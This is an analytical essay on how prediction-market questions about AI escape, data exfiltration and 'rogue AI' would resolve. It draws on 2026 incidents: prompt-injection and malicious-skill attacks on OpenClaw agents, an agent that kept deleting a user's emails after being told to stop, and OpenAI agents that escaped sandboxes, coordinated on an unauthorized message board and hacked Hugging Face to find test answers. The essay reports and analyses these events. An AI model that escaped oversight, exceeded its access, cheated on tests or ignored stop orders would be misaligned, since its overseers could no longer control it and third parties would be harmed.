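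The longest argument for YES ran over three comments, apparently all from one trader. In the first, the trader cited "What Would Elon Do?" and CVE-2026-25253, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and called the price of 52% fair or slightly too low. In the second, with the price at 50%, the trader had increased its stake to Ṁ75 and listed reports by Cisco, Trend Micro, Palo Alto Networks and others. In the third, about two weeks before the close, the price was 53% and the trader put the true chance at about 72%, which implied an expected profit of Ṁ0.19 on each share bought at Ṁ0.53.

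All three comments relied on the description, which lists research by security companies and proof-of-concept demonstrations as acceptable evidence. The trader thought the main risk was how the creator would interpret the criteria.

Marvin instead treated the market as a question about escape. It wrote that it had "zero interest in exfiltrating" because its value depended on people trusting it, and that 52% felt about right. A comment from an account running inside OpenClaw, possibly Marvin again, added that agents gain abilities "through trust, not escape". Whether a bot wants to leave is relevant to a market about escape, but not to one about a malicious skill that tricks a bot into sending out a password file. Nobody in the comments pointed out that the two sides were reading different texts.

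The user Spencer Pogorzelski suggested that someone might tell a bot to make money on Manifold, and that the bot might find this market, buy YES and then exfiltrate something without having been told to. Someone, probably PierreS, replied, "you could also accuse me of baiting".

By 23 February the market's probability had reached 67%, with 45 traders. In the most recent comment, CalibratedGhosts wrote that it held YES but that "autonomous intent" was hard to prove and the standard was high.

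### What the evidence shows

According to the first of the three comments, researchers had found the skill "What Would Elon Do?" sending .env files full of keys to a private server. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports instead that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, wrote the skill to show how easily he could get people to install one. He used a script to add 4,000 fake downloads so that it looked popular. When somebody ran the skill, it displayed the message "YOU JUST GOT PWNED (harmlessly.)".

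HackingPassion's *OpenClaw Moltbot Clawdbot Security Nightmare* adds that developers in seven countries installed it and that it only pinged O'Reilly's server to prove it had run. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, also classifies it as a proof of concept.

This is compatible with most of the Cisco post. A ping is a silent network call to the author's server, so it technically sends data. But Chang and colleagues called the skill "functionally malware" without mentioning that a researcher had written it as a demonstration. They didn't specify that the data included keys, but the trader did. A news flash on the cryptocurrency site Coinlive went further and reported that the skill had robbed users of real assets.

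The trader would have had a better case with a different skill. On 5 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described one that posed as a weather tool. It fetched the weather but also sent the contents of the .env file to an outside address. No named commenter brought it up. Even this example is arguable, because the theft is in the skill's ordinary program code, and the bot that runs the code may never "decide" to send anything.

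CVE-2026-25253 is weaker evidence than the comments suggest. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) explains that older versions of the software accepted an address from a web link, connected to it without asking and sent it a token, which works like a password. The owner first has to click on a malicious link or visit a malicious page, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the victim's browser makes the connection. The language model plays no part, so it is a stretch to call this the bot's own action, even though data leaves without the owner's approval and the market's description accepts CVE reports as a source.

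In the third comment, the trader also cited an experiment by the security company Noma, claiming that Noma had extracted .env files "across 135K exposed instances". In the first comment, 135,000 was another company's count of clawdbots reachable from the internet, so the trader seems to have merged that count with Noma's experiment. In Noma's account, as longform.social reproduces it, an attacker joins a public chat server that has a clawdbot on it and tells the bot to search its owner's files for passwords. The bot sends them to the attacker within 30 seconds.

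One test that no commenter mentioned comes closer to fitting the market's description. According to HackingPassion, someone emailed instructions to a clawdbot's owner. When the bot checked the inbox, it took the instructions to be legitimate and forwarded the owner's last five emails to an outside address. Nobody installed anything, and the bot itself sent the data.

There is much less evidence for an escape. AI Fire's *OpenClaw AI Bot Just Spawns Itself Online for Real*, an undated newsletter item, passes on a claim that an agent rented a server, started a copy of itself there and used cryptocurrency to buy the copy access to a model. AI Fire hedges the claim with "If even 50% of this story is true". The episode would count as self-exfiltration in the strict sense only if the bot had also put the copy beyond its owner's control.

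Krebs on Security reports that a human attacker tampered with Cline, an AI coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent. OpenClaw did not move itself to any of those machines.

| Evidence | Title: did a bot move itself to another host? | Description: did a bot send out data by its own actions, with no direct human instruction at the time? |
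|---|---|---|
| "What Would Elon Do?" | No | Arguably, if a ping counts as data |
| Fake weather skill | No | Good case, if running the skill's code is the bot's own action |
| CVE-2026-25253 | No | Weak case: the browser sends the token after the owner opens a link |
| Noma's chat-server attack | No | Weak case: the attacker gives the order directly |
| Emailed instructions | No | Good case, unless the email is a direct instruction |
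| AI Fire's story | Arguably, if true | Yes, if true and nobody ordered it |

### Whether an attacker's add-on makes the act autonomous

In every row except the last, a human wanted the data sent out. The same is true of all four attacks in MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, which all began with a researcher playing the attacker. The market's resolution therefore depends partly on whether a bot counts as acting autonomously when it follows a stranger's orders without its owner knowing.

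The argument for YES depends on the words "at the time of exfiltration". Suppose a hacker uploads a skill on Monday, and on Friday a bot loads it and sends out a password file while the hacker and the owner are asleep. No human gives an order on Friday. The owner installed the skill, but the description allows setup by a human. The trader made roughly this argument, writing that the owner "did not intend or direct the exfiltration".

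The argument for NO is that the hacker's instructions are human instructions no matter when the bot reads them, even if it is tricked into following them. The description also refers to skills "explicitly instructing" the bot, which makes it harder to argue that nobody instructed it.

It would make more sense to ask whose instructions matter than when the attacker wrote them. If only the owner's instructions matter, all three attacks count, but if anyone's do, none of them does. A rule based on timing would count the fake weather skill and exclude Noma's attack, because Noma's attacker is in the chat giving orders. The email would fall between the two. Separating the attacks this way seems arbitrary, since they are much the same from the owner's point of view.

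Older questions would mostly have excluded these attacks. vluzko's "rogue AI" market covers harmful goals that develop spontaneously, but in these attacks the goal is the hacker's. The background to Metaculus 16014 describes an AI acting "without human guidance". But the test in the Manifold market based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative is only whether the people deploying or using the AI told it to break in, so an incident in which a hacker tricks somebody else's agent might still qualify.

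In the best-documented case of a clawdbot acting against its human's wishes with no attacker involved, the agent deleted emails but sent nothing to another host. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, described the incident on social media in late February. She had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her messages ordering it to stop, so she had to run to the computer.

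### A price that depended on the ruling

PierreS's final resolution and reasons are unknown. The last known price is 67% on 23 February, when nobody had yet said in the comments whether the title or the description would decide the outcome. The market was scheduled to close eight days later, on 3 March. Either resolution would have been defensible, so moderators would probably have let it stand under Manifold's rules.

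The pricing formula shows how much of the 67% was a bet on PierreS. Suppose traders gave a proven escape a 2% chance and took it for granted that research on data leaks would be available. If *r* is the chance that PierreS would accept that research,

0.67 = 0.02 + 0.98 × r

so *r* is about 66%. At the earlier price of 50%, *r* would have been about 49%. On these assumptions, almost the entire price at both dates was a forecast of the ruling.

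Eliza's warning the following month about AI-generated descriptions fits this market. A creator who asks an AI for a description gets several paragraphs that look thorough, and may not notice that they describe a different question. One sentence would have prevented the problem, such as "Leaking data does not count unless the bot also moves itself."

AI accounts then argued from the AI-written text and cited as proof some of the research it was based on. So traders who saw the same claims in the description and in several comments had less independent evidence than it seemed.

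AI traders sometimes argue for NO. In spring 2026, an AI trader in Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce*, a market on the theft of model weights, also started from the explicit criteria, put the chance at 18% and bet on NO at a price of about 41%.

### "Can you share the API keys?"

CalibratedGhosts took part in a more direct argument under Manifold's *By March, will >10 agent on moltbook be jailbroken*. The market was about whether more than ten agents would be "jailbroken and share sensitive information", and it has no visible criteria. "Jailbroken" usually means that someone has talked an AI into breaking its rules, and CalibratedGhosts noted that ten cases would be harder to find under that definition. If agents that carelessly posted secrets also counted, ten would be "trivially achievable". CalibratedGhosts bet on YES at 57%.

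It also claimed to have seen agents post keys and server passwords in public Moltbook threads. The user Mikhail Samin asked to see the keys of ten such agents. CalibratedGhosts refused, saying that sharing them would add to the harm.

That is a reasonable way to handle a stolen password, but traders had to rely on the word of an account that stood to gain from a YES. The account could perhaps have linked to a few threads whose authors had since changed their passwords. It also changed its story, writing in one comment that the agents had posted secrets without any adversarial prompting and in a later one that somebody had tricked some of them into it. The market stood at 65% on 23 February, with 14 traders, and its resolution is unknown. As in PierreS's market, the dispute was over leaked data, and nobody claimed that an agent had escaped.

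### Loss of control, with a price tag

Another market from early 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, has an AI-written description. It resolves YES if an AI system "loses control" in 2026 and directly causes more than $100 million in damage. The damage threshold makes it much less open to this kind of dispute.

The definition of losing control covers an AI that operates in ways its developers didn't intend, evades human oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The first of these includes almost any serious malfunction. In February, Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that an OpenAI employee had built to trade cryptocurrency, gave all its holdings to a social media user who had asked for a small donation. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) valued the holdings at $441,000. The agent's developer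 clearly hadn't intended the transfer, so it fits the definition, but the loss would have had to be about 227 times as large to qualify.

The description contradicts itself about such mistakes, so traders on both sides could cite it in a dispute. Its background section mentions a chatbot's false answer that wiped $100 billion off a company's market value, a thousand times the threshold. A repeat in 2026 would seem to count, because developers don't intend their chatbots to give false answers and the criteria include economic harm from market disruptions. But the closing notes list "hallucinations", the usual term for such answers, among the things that fall short of "true loss of control".

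It is clearer about human attackers. Damage from "misuse by humans" doesn't count, so if a malicious skill had emptied $100 million from the accounts of OpenClaw users, the answer would probably have been NO. PierreS's description has no such exclusion, and the traders argued over that omission.

In the comments, one trader found it hard to imagine a loss of control costing $100 million unless the AI could also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. That trader was thinking of an escape, which PierreS's title suggests but the criteria don't require. A trading program that stayed on its own machine and lost $100 million through an unintended error could meet them.

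Another trader asked whether 2026 incidents from before the market's creation would count, and the creator said they would. By 9 May, nobody had added this answer to the description. By comparison, the description of Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had eight AI summaries of its creator's comments by mid-June.

Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires serious damage to a company worth more than $10 billion, caused by an agent that insiders switched on deliberately without meaning it to damage the company. One example is a customer-service agent that irrecoverably deletes an important database. The market doesn't use the phrase "loss of control", and checking who switched on an agent is easier than deciding whether anyone had control of it. It was at 21% on 19 April, with seven traders.

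On the same day, the $100 million market was at 22% on Manifold, with 23 traders. By 9 May it was still open and had risen to 25%, with 26 traders. No later price is known, so it is unclear how traders responded to the attack on Hugging Face that July.

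## From July 2026: real break-ins test the old wordings

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own but didn't yet know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Question writers, who had spent three years guessing what such an event would look like, could now check their wordings against a real one.

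### What the agents did

OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes cut off from the public internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents got onto the internet from 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test, ExploitGym. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran commands on 41 "workers", units of the service that processes datasets, and took passwords, private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

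At OpenAI's request, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). Roughly 700 of their transcripts show an agent taking part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an explanatory website, *The Hugging Face Incident*.

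### The clauses and the facts

The last column of this table is an interpretation of each question's wording, not a ruling by Metaculus, Manifold or a market's creator.

| Question | Clause | Fact | Met, failed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 16014 | "reported" | The victim, OpenAI and major news outlets all described the break-in | Met |
| Metaculus 16014 | "unauthorized access to another computer system" | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | Met |
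| Metaculus 16014 | "independently" | OpenAI told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face | Unclear, probably met |
| Metaculus 34397 | "outside its designated environment" | The agents left their sandboxes and entered another company's systems | Met, but the date is unclear |
| Metaculus 31330 | The AI replicates itself onto 50 or more devices | Agents ran a small control program on 41 workers | Failed |
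| Metaculus 31330 | At least 10 devices belong to a different owner | The 41 workers all belonged to Hugging Face's service | Failed |
| vluzko's market | "major AI" | The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of comparable scale | Met |
| vluzko's market | "not trained to cause harm" | OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents | Probably met |
| vluzko's market | Causes or attempts "significant harm" | Agents took passwords, code and private data | Probably met |
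| Power-seeking and shutdown | The AI autonomously engages in hacking or a similar act | As above | Met |
| Power-seeking and shutdown | Its developers try to disable it | OpenAI stopped running the research model and locked up its weights | Met |
| Power-seeking and shutdown | It cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI compares its scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably met |

No known resolution, moderator's note or request to resolve any of these questions mentions the attack. The last known forecast on each question predates July 2026. The closest thing to a precedent is the version of 16014 that covered only December 2024, which Metaculus resolved NO, but nothing on this scale had happened by then.

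The lack of a known ruling is weak evidence of how anyone reads the criteria. Question 16014 runs to the end of 2032 and vluzko's market to 2029, so an administrator or creator who is unsure can wait. A clearer incident may happen in the meantime and spare them the decision. It is not known whether anyone has asked Manifold's moderators to press vluzko for a ruling.

### "Independently", when the task is to hack

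Unlike the bookshop's agent in the earlier example, OpenAI's agents had instructions to break into something, which gives a forecaster who wants a NO on 16014 an argument. OpenAI had chosen a hacking test, given the agents the tools for it, and turned off the software that normally blocks such work. Christopher Whyte, a security scholar, told his university, VCU, that the incident's significance depends partly on whether a model "actually hacked a company on its own". He did not think it marked a point of no return.

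But the agents' instructions didn't cover breaking into systems outside the test. ExploitGym gives an agent a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to attack a practice system. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the test explicitly asked for the "intended method". OpenAI concedes this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) took a similar view in *AI Gone Rogue*, which considers whether the company might be liable under American hacking law. They wrote that the models had acted "with no direct human instruction".

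Under each of the three readings of "independently" discussed earlier, the attack gets the same answer as the bookshop's agent. Nobody ordered a break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody guided the agents during it, since OpenAI didn't know about it. But the break-in did serve a task that a person had set. The case for NO is strong only if serving such a task rules out independence.

Alexander objects to this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Some people had played down the attack because the AI was only doing what it was told. He answers that the same is true of the paperclip maximizer, the AI in a well-known thought experiment that kills everyone in order to make paperclips as instructed. If pursuing a human's goal by terrible means doesn't count as misbehaviour, hardly anything an AI does will. The objection also applies to 16014, because the question would have almost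 no way to resolve YES if a word in it excluded every break-in committed in the course of a task.

An expert interviewed by PolitiFact used a much looser test, saying that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. The attack easily meets that test, but so does a lot of ordinary work, because people use agents so that they don't have to outline every action.

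The test's design complicates the question of blame. David Spies, whose analysis Alexander summarizes, noticed that many of ExploitGym's puzzles have more than one solution, and a second AI judges whether the agent found the one the designers intended. An agent that sees two ways in can guess which one they intended, with a good chance of failing, or look for the answers. This explains why cheating was attractive, but it doesn't mean that any human guided the break-in, so it has little bearing on the word "independently".

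A ruling of NO would be easier to defend if the formal criteria of 16014 exclude safety tests, as those of the scam question do. The background passage on Manifold's copy favors YES somewhat, because it expresses particular interest in actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted, and OpenAI calls the attack unintended. But the attack was not wholly unpredictable. thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who had told a journalist that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

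### When did it happen?

Metaculus 34397 is a date question, so an administrator who accepts that an AI gained unauthorized access "outside its designated environment" must also choose the day events met the criteria. OpenAI's report contains several possible dates, some two months before the attack that made the news.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Fit with the title of 34397 |
|---|---|---|
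| 13 May | An agent with permission to browse the web used a stranger's exposed access token to look for a file on Hugging Face | Arguable: it could visit the site, but nobody had let it use the token |
| 26 May | Agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face | Good |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of a software server inside OpenAI | Good, unless that server was part of their designated environment |
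| 8 July | Agents got onto the public internet and opened a public page | Weak: they left their environment, but anyone may read a public page |
| 11 July | Agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems and ran commands there | Clear |

The owners had accidentally left these tokens where anyone could find them. Using one is still unauthorized in the ordinary sense, just as finding a key in a door doesn't give you permission to enter. But an administrator might prefer 11 July, because nobody could reasonably dispute that date. Choosing it would also avoid having to decide whether the agents' environment included a server they were allowed to use but not control.

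Both choices could prove wrong if newly published details of an earlier sandbox escape showed that a model had entered an outside system in 2025. The correct date would then be months earlier. This risk is greater than for a yes/no question such as 16014, where an older case could strengthen a YES only if it happened after the question opened.

### The forecast and the event

On 24 November 2025, the 16 forecasters on Metaculus question 34397 had a median date of 20 November 2028 and gave the event a 25% chance of happening by 8 April 2027. If 11 July 2026 is the right date, the event came 28 months before the median and nine months before the April date.

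That makes the forecast look poor, but it doesn't show how unlikely the forecasters thought such an early date was. The lower quartile was 500 days away when they made the forecast and the attack came after 229. If the risk was the same on each of those days, their forecast gave the event a chance of

1 − 0.75^(229/500) ≈ 12%

of happening by 11 July. For 13 May, the figure is about 9%. Events with a one-in-eight chance happen all the time, so one early date is weak evidence that the forecasters were badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence against anyone who was confident that nothing would happen before 2028.

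Metaculus forecasters hadn't been growing complacent, either. On 4 July 2025, their lower quartile was 30 January 2027, which was 575 days away. By November it had moved back to April 2027, but that was only 500 days away.

Forecasters on 16014 seem to have expected a qualifying event sooner than those on 34397. In late June 2025, 16014 stood at 95%, which would mean a 50% chance by about March 2027 if the risk were equal every year until the end of 2032. The median on 34397 at the time was July 2028, even though its title doesn't require the access to be independent or reported. Someone could have held both views if they expected the risk to grow as models improved, since more of the probability on 16014 would then fall in later years. Otherwise, the two groups disagreed, or those on 34397 interpreted unauthorized access more strictly.

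Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the models' ability to do this shouldn't have surprised anyone, because expert assessments and hacking benchmarks already pointed to it. The attack required at least three previously unknown security flaws. But question 34397 also required a model to use its hacking skill on somebody who hadn't agreed to it, and benchmarks don't measure how likely that is.

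### Training, harm and the word "rogue"

vluzko's Manifold market requires that nobody trained the AI to cause harm, a condition that is hard to apply to a model that had practised hacking. OpenAI's account of the research model's training makes it a little easier, because the company trained the model to be "highly persistent and diligent" and to work with other agents, among other skills, and persistence isn't harmful in itself.

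The research model had also been in training during weeks when a mistake let agents reach the internet and leave one another messages. It may have learned then that escaping a sandbox helps with a task. vluzko excludes an AI that a graduate student "deliberately" trains to escape from sandboxes, but OpenAI did not do this deliberately. An unintended aim that a model picks up from a fault in its training is close to what vluzko calls "spontaneously developing harmful goals". The best counterargument is that the aim, a good score on a test, was harmless. The agents were just far better at achieving it than OpenAI had planned for, and vluzko also excludes unexpected capability.

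Alexander also quotes a different doubt from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well. If so, the attack might not show that such training fails. That matters a great deal for AI safety research but not for this market, because vluzko's condition is about training to do harm, and a model without alignment training can still meet it.

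The market resolves YES if the AI "causes" significant harm, whatever it intended. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI also said that the models had no malicious intent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the clean-up, in which the company replaced passwords and tokens, brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

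The best argument that this was "significant" is vluzko's own list of examples, which includes a chatbot whose output allows arbitrary code to run on the servers underneath it. That example doesn't mention any damage afterwards. On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and other agents later ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. vluzko would find it hard to rule NO without abandoning that example.

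The market's title contains the phrase "rogue AI", which not everybody would apply here. Alexander mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. Journalists used the word "rogue" freely, as Nolan (2026) did the day after the announcement in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. vluzko's criteria don't depend on the word, but a market that relied on headlines would have resolved YES at once, and one that used Hammond's definition would probably still be open.

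### Forty-one workers and no copies

The 41 workers are not comparable to the 50 or more devices onto which an AI must replicate itself under Metaculus 31330. The agents installed a small program on the workers that collected commands and sent back the results, while the models giving the commands kept running on OpenAI's computers. Several workers can also share a machine, so 41 workers may be fewer than 41 devices.

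Copies of the student's agent in the earlier example might count for 31330, even though that agent sends every decision to a commercial model. The program at Hugging Face also depended on a model running elsewhere. But each copy of the student's agent consults the model itself to decide what to do, while the program on the Hugging Face workers acted only on commands from agents that were already running, so it was not a copy of an AI.

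A trader arguing for YES would face further obstacles. At least one copy must itself replicate, but OpenAI describes agents installing the program, not the program spreading. Even if the trader argued that other machines took the total above 50, at least 10 of the machines would still have to belong to someone other than the largest owner.

The 1,200 agents don't help either, because they hadn't multiplied from a single escaped agent. OpenAI had started them to run its tests, and they then found one another.

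### A question about 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about power-seeking has a deadline of 2050. Its literal conditions are an act such as hacking, followed by an attempt by the developers to disable the system. Events in July 2026 may already have met them.

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage. OpenAI acted in response to the attack, so the old worry about the word "after", that a company might retire a model for unrelated reasons, doesn't apply here.

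One reason to hesitate is that the shutdown may be temporary, since OpenAI has left room to bring models back under tighter controls, although the criteria don't require a permanent shutdown. Another is that the research model was a prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell. The question used a shutdown as a sign that a company took the danger seriously enough to give up something valuable, and setting aside a prototype is a weaker sign of that than withdrawing a product that brings in revenue.

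This affects how informative a YES would be. In the original study, superforecasters expected a YES to multiply their estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2.4 on average. They may have had in mind a system that sought power for its own sake, or at least one that resisted its makers. A swarm that took over servers to cheat on an exam also fits the wording, but a forecaster could accept that ruling and still change their estimate much less.

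Two Manifold markets from the earlier sections are further from YES. The one based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative requires a deployed AI, which Manifold explains as "used in the real world, not just a lab demo". The public could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the attack ran in an internal test without the usual safeguards. The other market requires "over" $100 million in damage from a loss of control in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as a warning sign of loss of control, so that part is arguable, but damage on that scale has not been established. According to Alexander, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million to build cyber defences. That request isn't a measure of damage, and damage of exactly $100 million wouldn't meet the criteria anyway.

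### More break-ins

The attack prompted other companies to look through their records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and entered outside organizations' production systems. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Claude was working in the environment of a company that helps Anthropic run its tests. According to Common Dreams, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research system.

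These incidents raise the same difficulty with "independently". If a model mistook a real company's server for the practice target it had been told to attack, someone could argue that it was still following instructions. That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents, because they went to Hugging Face looking for answers.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If that rate held and the runs were independent of one another, another batch of the same size would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one break-in:

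1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95

The estimate is rough because it comes from only three cases, and the companies have since tightened their sandboxes. But it suggests how forecasters could have been right to give question 16014 such a high probability without thinking that any particular agent was likely to misbehave. Companies run an enormous number of these tests, and one break-in is enough for the question to resolve Yes.

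OpenAI also found that during the Hugging Face attack, its agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read what was there. Some people took this to mean that OpenAI had hacked four more companies, but OpenAI distinguished between entering an account and compromising a whole platform. The title of question 16014 doesn't make that distinction. Logging in to one stranger's account is arguably access to "another computer system", though it's much less impressive than what most forecasters probably had in mind.

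PolitiFact describes two more incidents. In one, an agent created fake identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code. In the other, an agent moved its handler up a waiting list by getting someone else removed from it. The second incident would probably interest vluzko less, because losing a place on a waiting list is a small harm unless the list is for something like an organ transplant.

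It is tempting to think that so many candidates must guarantee a YES on 16014. Suppose an administrator had a 50% chance of accepting any one of four break-ins. If the four decisions were unrelated, the chance of accepting at least one would be

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

But the decisions are closely related. An administrator who thinks an agent can't act independently during a hacking test would reject every case that arose in one, and the probability would stay near 50%. A break-in by an agent doing ordinary office work would raise the probability much more than another sandbox escape would.

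### Did the swarm take OpenAI's weights?

Unlike the questions above, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, question 45467, was written after the attack. It is about whether the agents got the weights of any OpenAI model out of the company. On 9 September, it had four comments and a community prediction of 7% from 14 forecasters. No ruling on it is known.

The answer matters because OpenAI could stop the agents by turning off its own machines. If the agents had taken the research model's weights and hidden them elsewhere, turning off those machines wouldn't have been enough, because somebody else, or possibly another agent, could have started the model again. That would bring the incident much closer to what Hammond means by a rogue AI.

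"Confirmed" is stronger than the "reported" of 16014, but the title doesn't specify who must do the confirming. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it has the logs and can recognize its own weights, but it also has reason to hope that nothing is found. An outsider who found an unfamiliar model on a rented server might struggle to prove where it came from without OpenAI's help.

The METR and Redwood researchers could confirm only what they were able to examine. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also redacted their report, though the researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they explicitly noted otherwise. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized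 OpenAI for offering such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the sort of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

METR wants deeper investigations too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full one could take weeks or months. On 9 September, the question had less than four months left. If investigators didn't confirm a theft of the weights until February 2027, the answer would still be NO.

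So the 7% isn't the chance that the swarm took weights. Leaving aside false confirmations,

P(weights taken) = 0.07 / P(confirmed before 2027, given that they were taken)

If forecasters thought a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, their 7% would imply a 14% chance that it happened. If they thought the chance of confirmation was 20%, it would imply a 35% chance. Two forecasters can therefore enter the same number but disagree about how likely a theft was, because one trusts OpenAI to find and disclose it and the other doesn't.

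The title's other words could also be disputed. On 19 July, after the attack was over, agents gained control of a cluster of machines inside OpenAI. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. If weights had left the company that day, a strict reader could say that they were taken by a different group of agents, not the "swarm" in the "Hugging Face incident".

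"Any OpenAI model weights" is broad too. OpenAI has published the weights of some of its models, which anyone can download from Hugging Face. An agent that copied those files from one server to another would have moved OpenAI model weights, but no sensible administrator would count it, because the files were already public. "Exfiltrated" is the word in the title that best excludes this case. It helps less if an agent took only part of a secret model's weights, which might be useless without the rest.

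No other question about the attack is known on either site, but two older ones partly cover the same subject. One is Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of*, which has a deadline at the end of 2026 and was at 41% on 9 May, two months before the attack. It resolves YES if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack and "believes" that someone stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The word "proprietary" excludes models whose weights are already public. An AI trader had brought up an April incident in which somebody gained unauthorized access to a preview of Claude Mythos, but using a model without permission isn't the same as taking its weights.

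The other question, from Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, is whether someone will steal or leak the weights of any frontier laboratory's AI system before 2030. "Leak" would fit if agents put the weights on a public website while trying to finish their test, even if nobody wanted to call it theft.

The Manifold market and Metaculus question 45467 could easily resolve differently. If OpenAI announced in November that it believed, but wasn't certain, that the swarm had taken some weights, there would be a strong case for resolving the Manifold market YES, provided its creator accepted that a company can suffer a cyberattack by its own agents. Metaculus would have to decide whether a stated belief counts as confirmation. If the police instead found the weights on a stranger's server and OpenAI refused to comment, Metaculus could reasonably call the theft confirmed, while the Manifold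 market would still depend on a statement from OpenAI.
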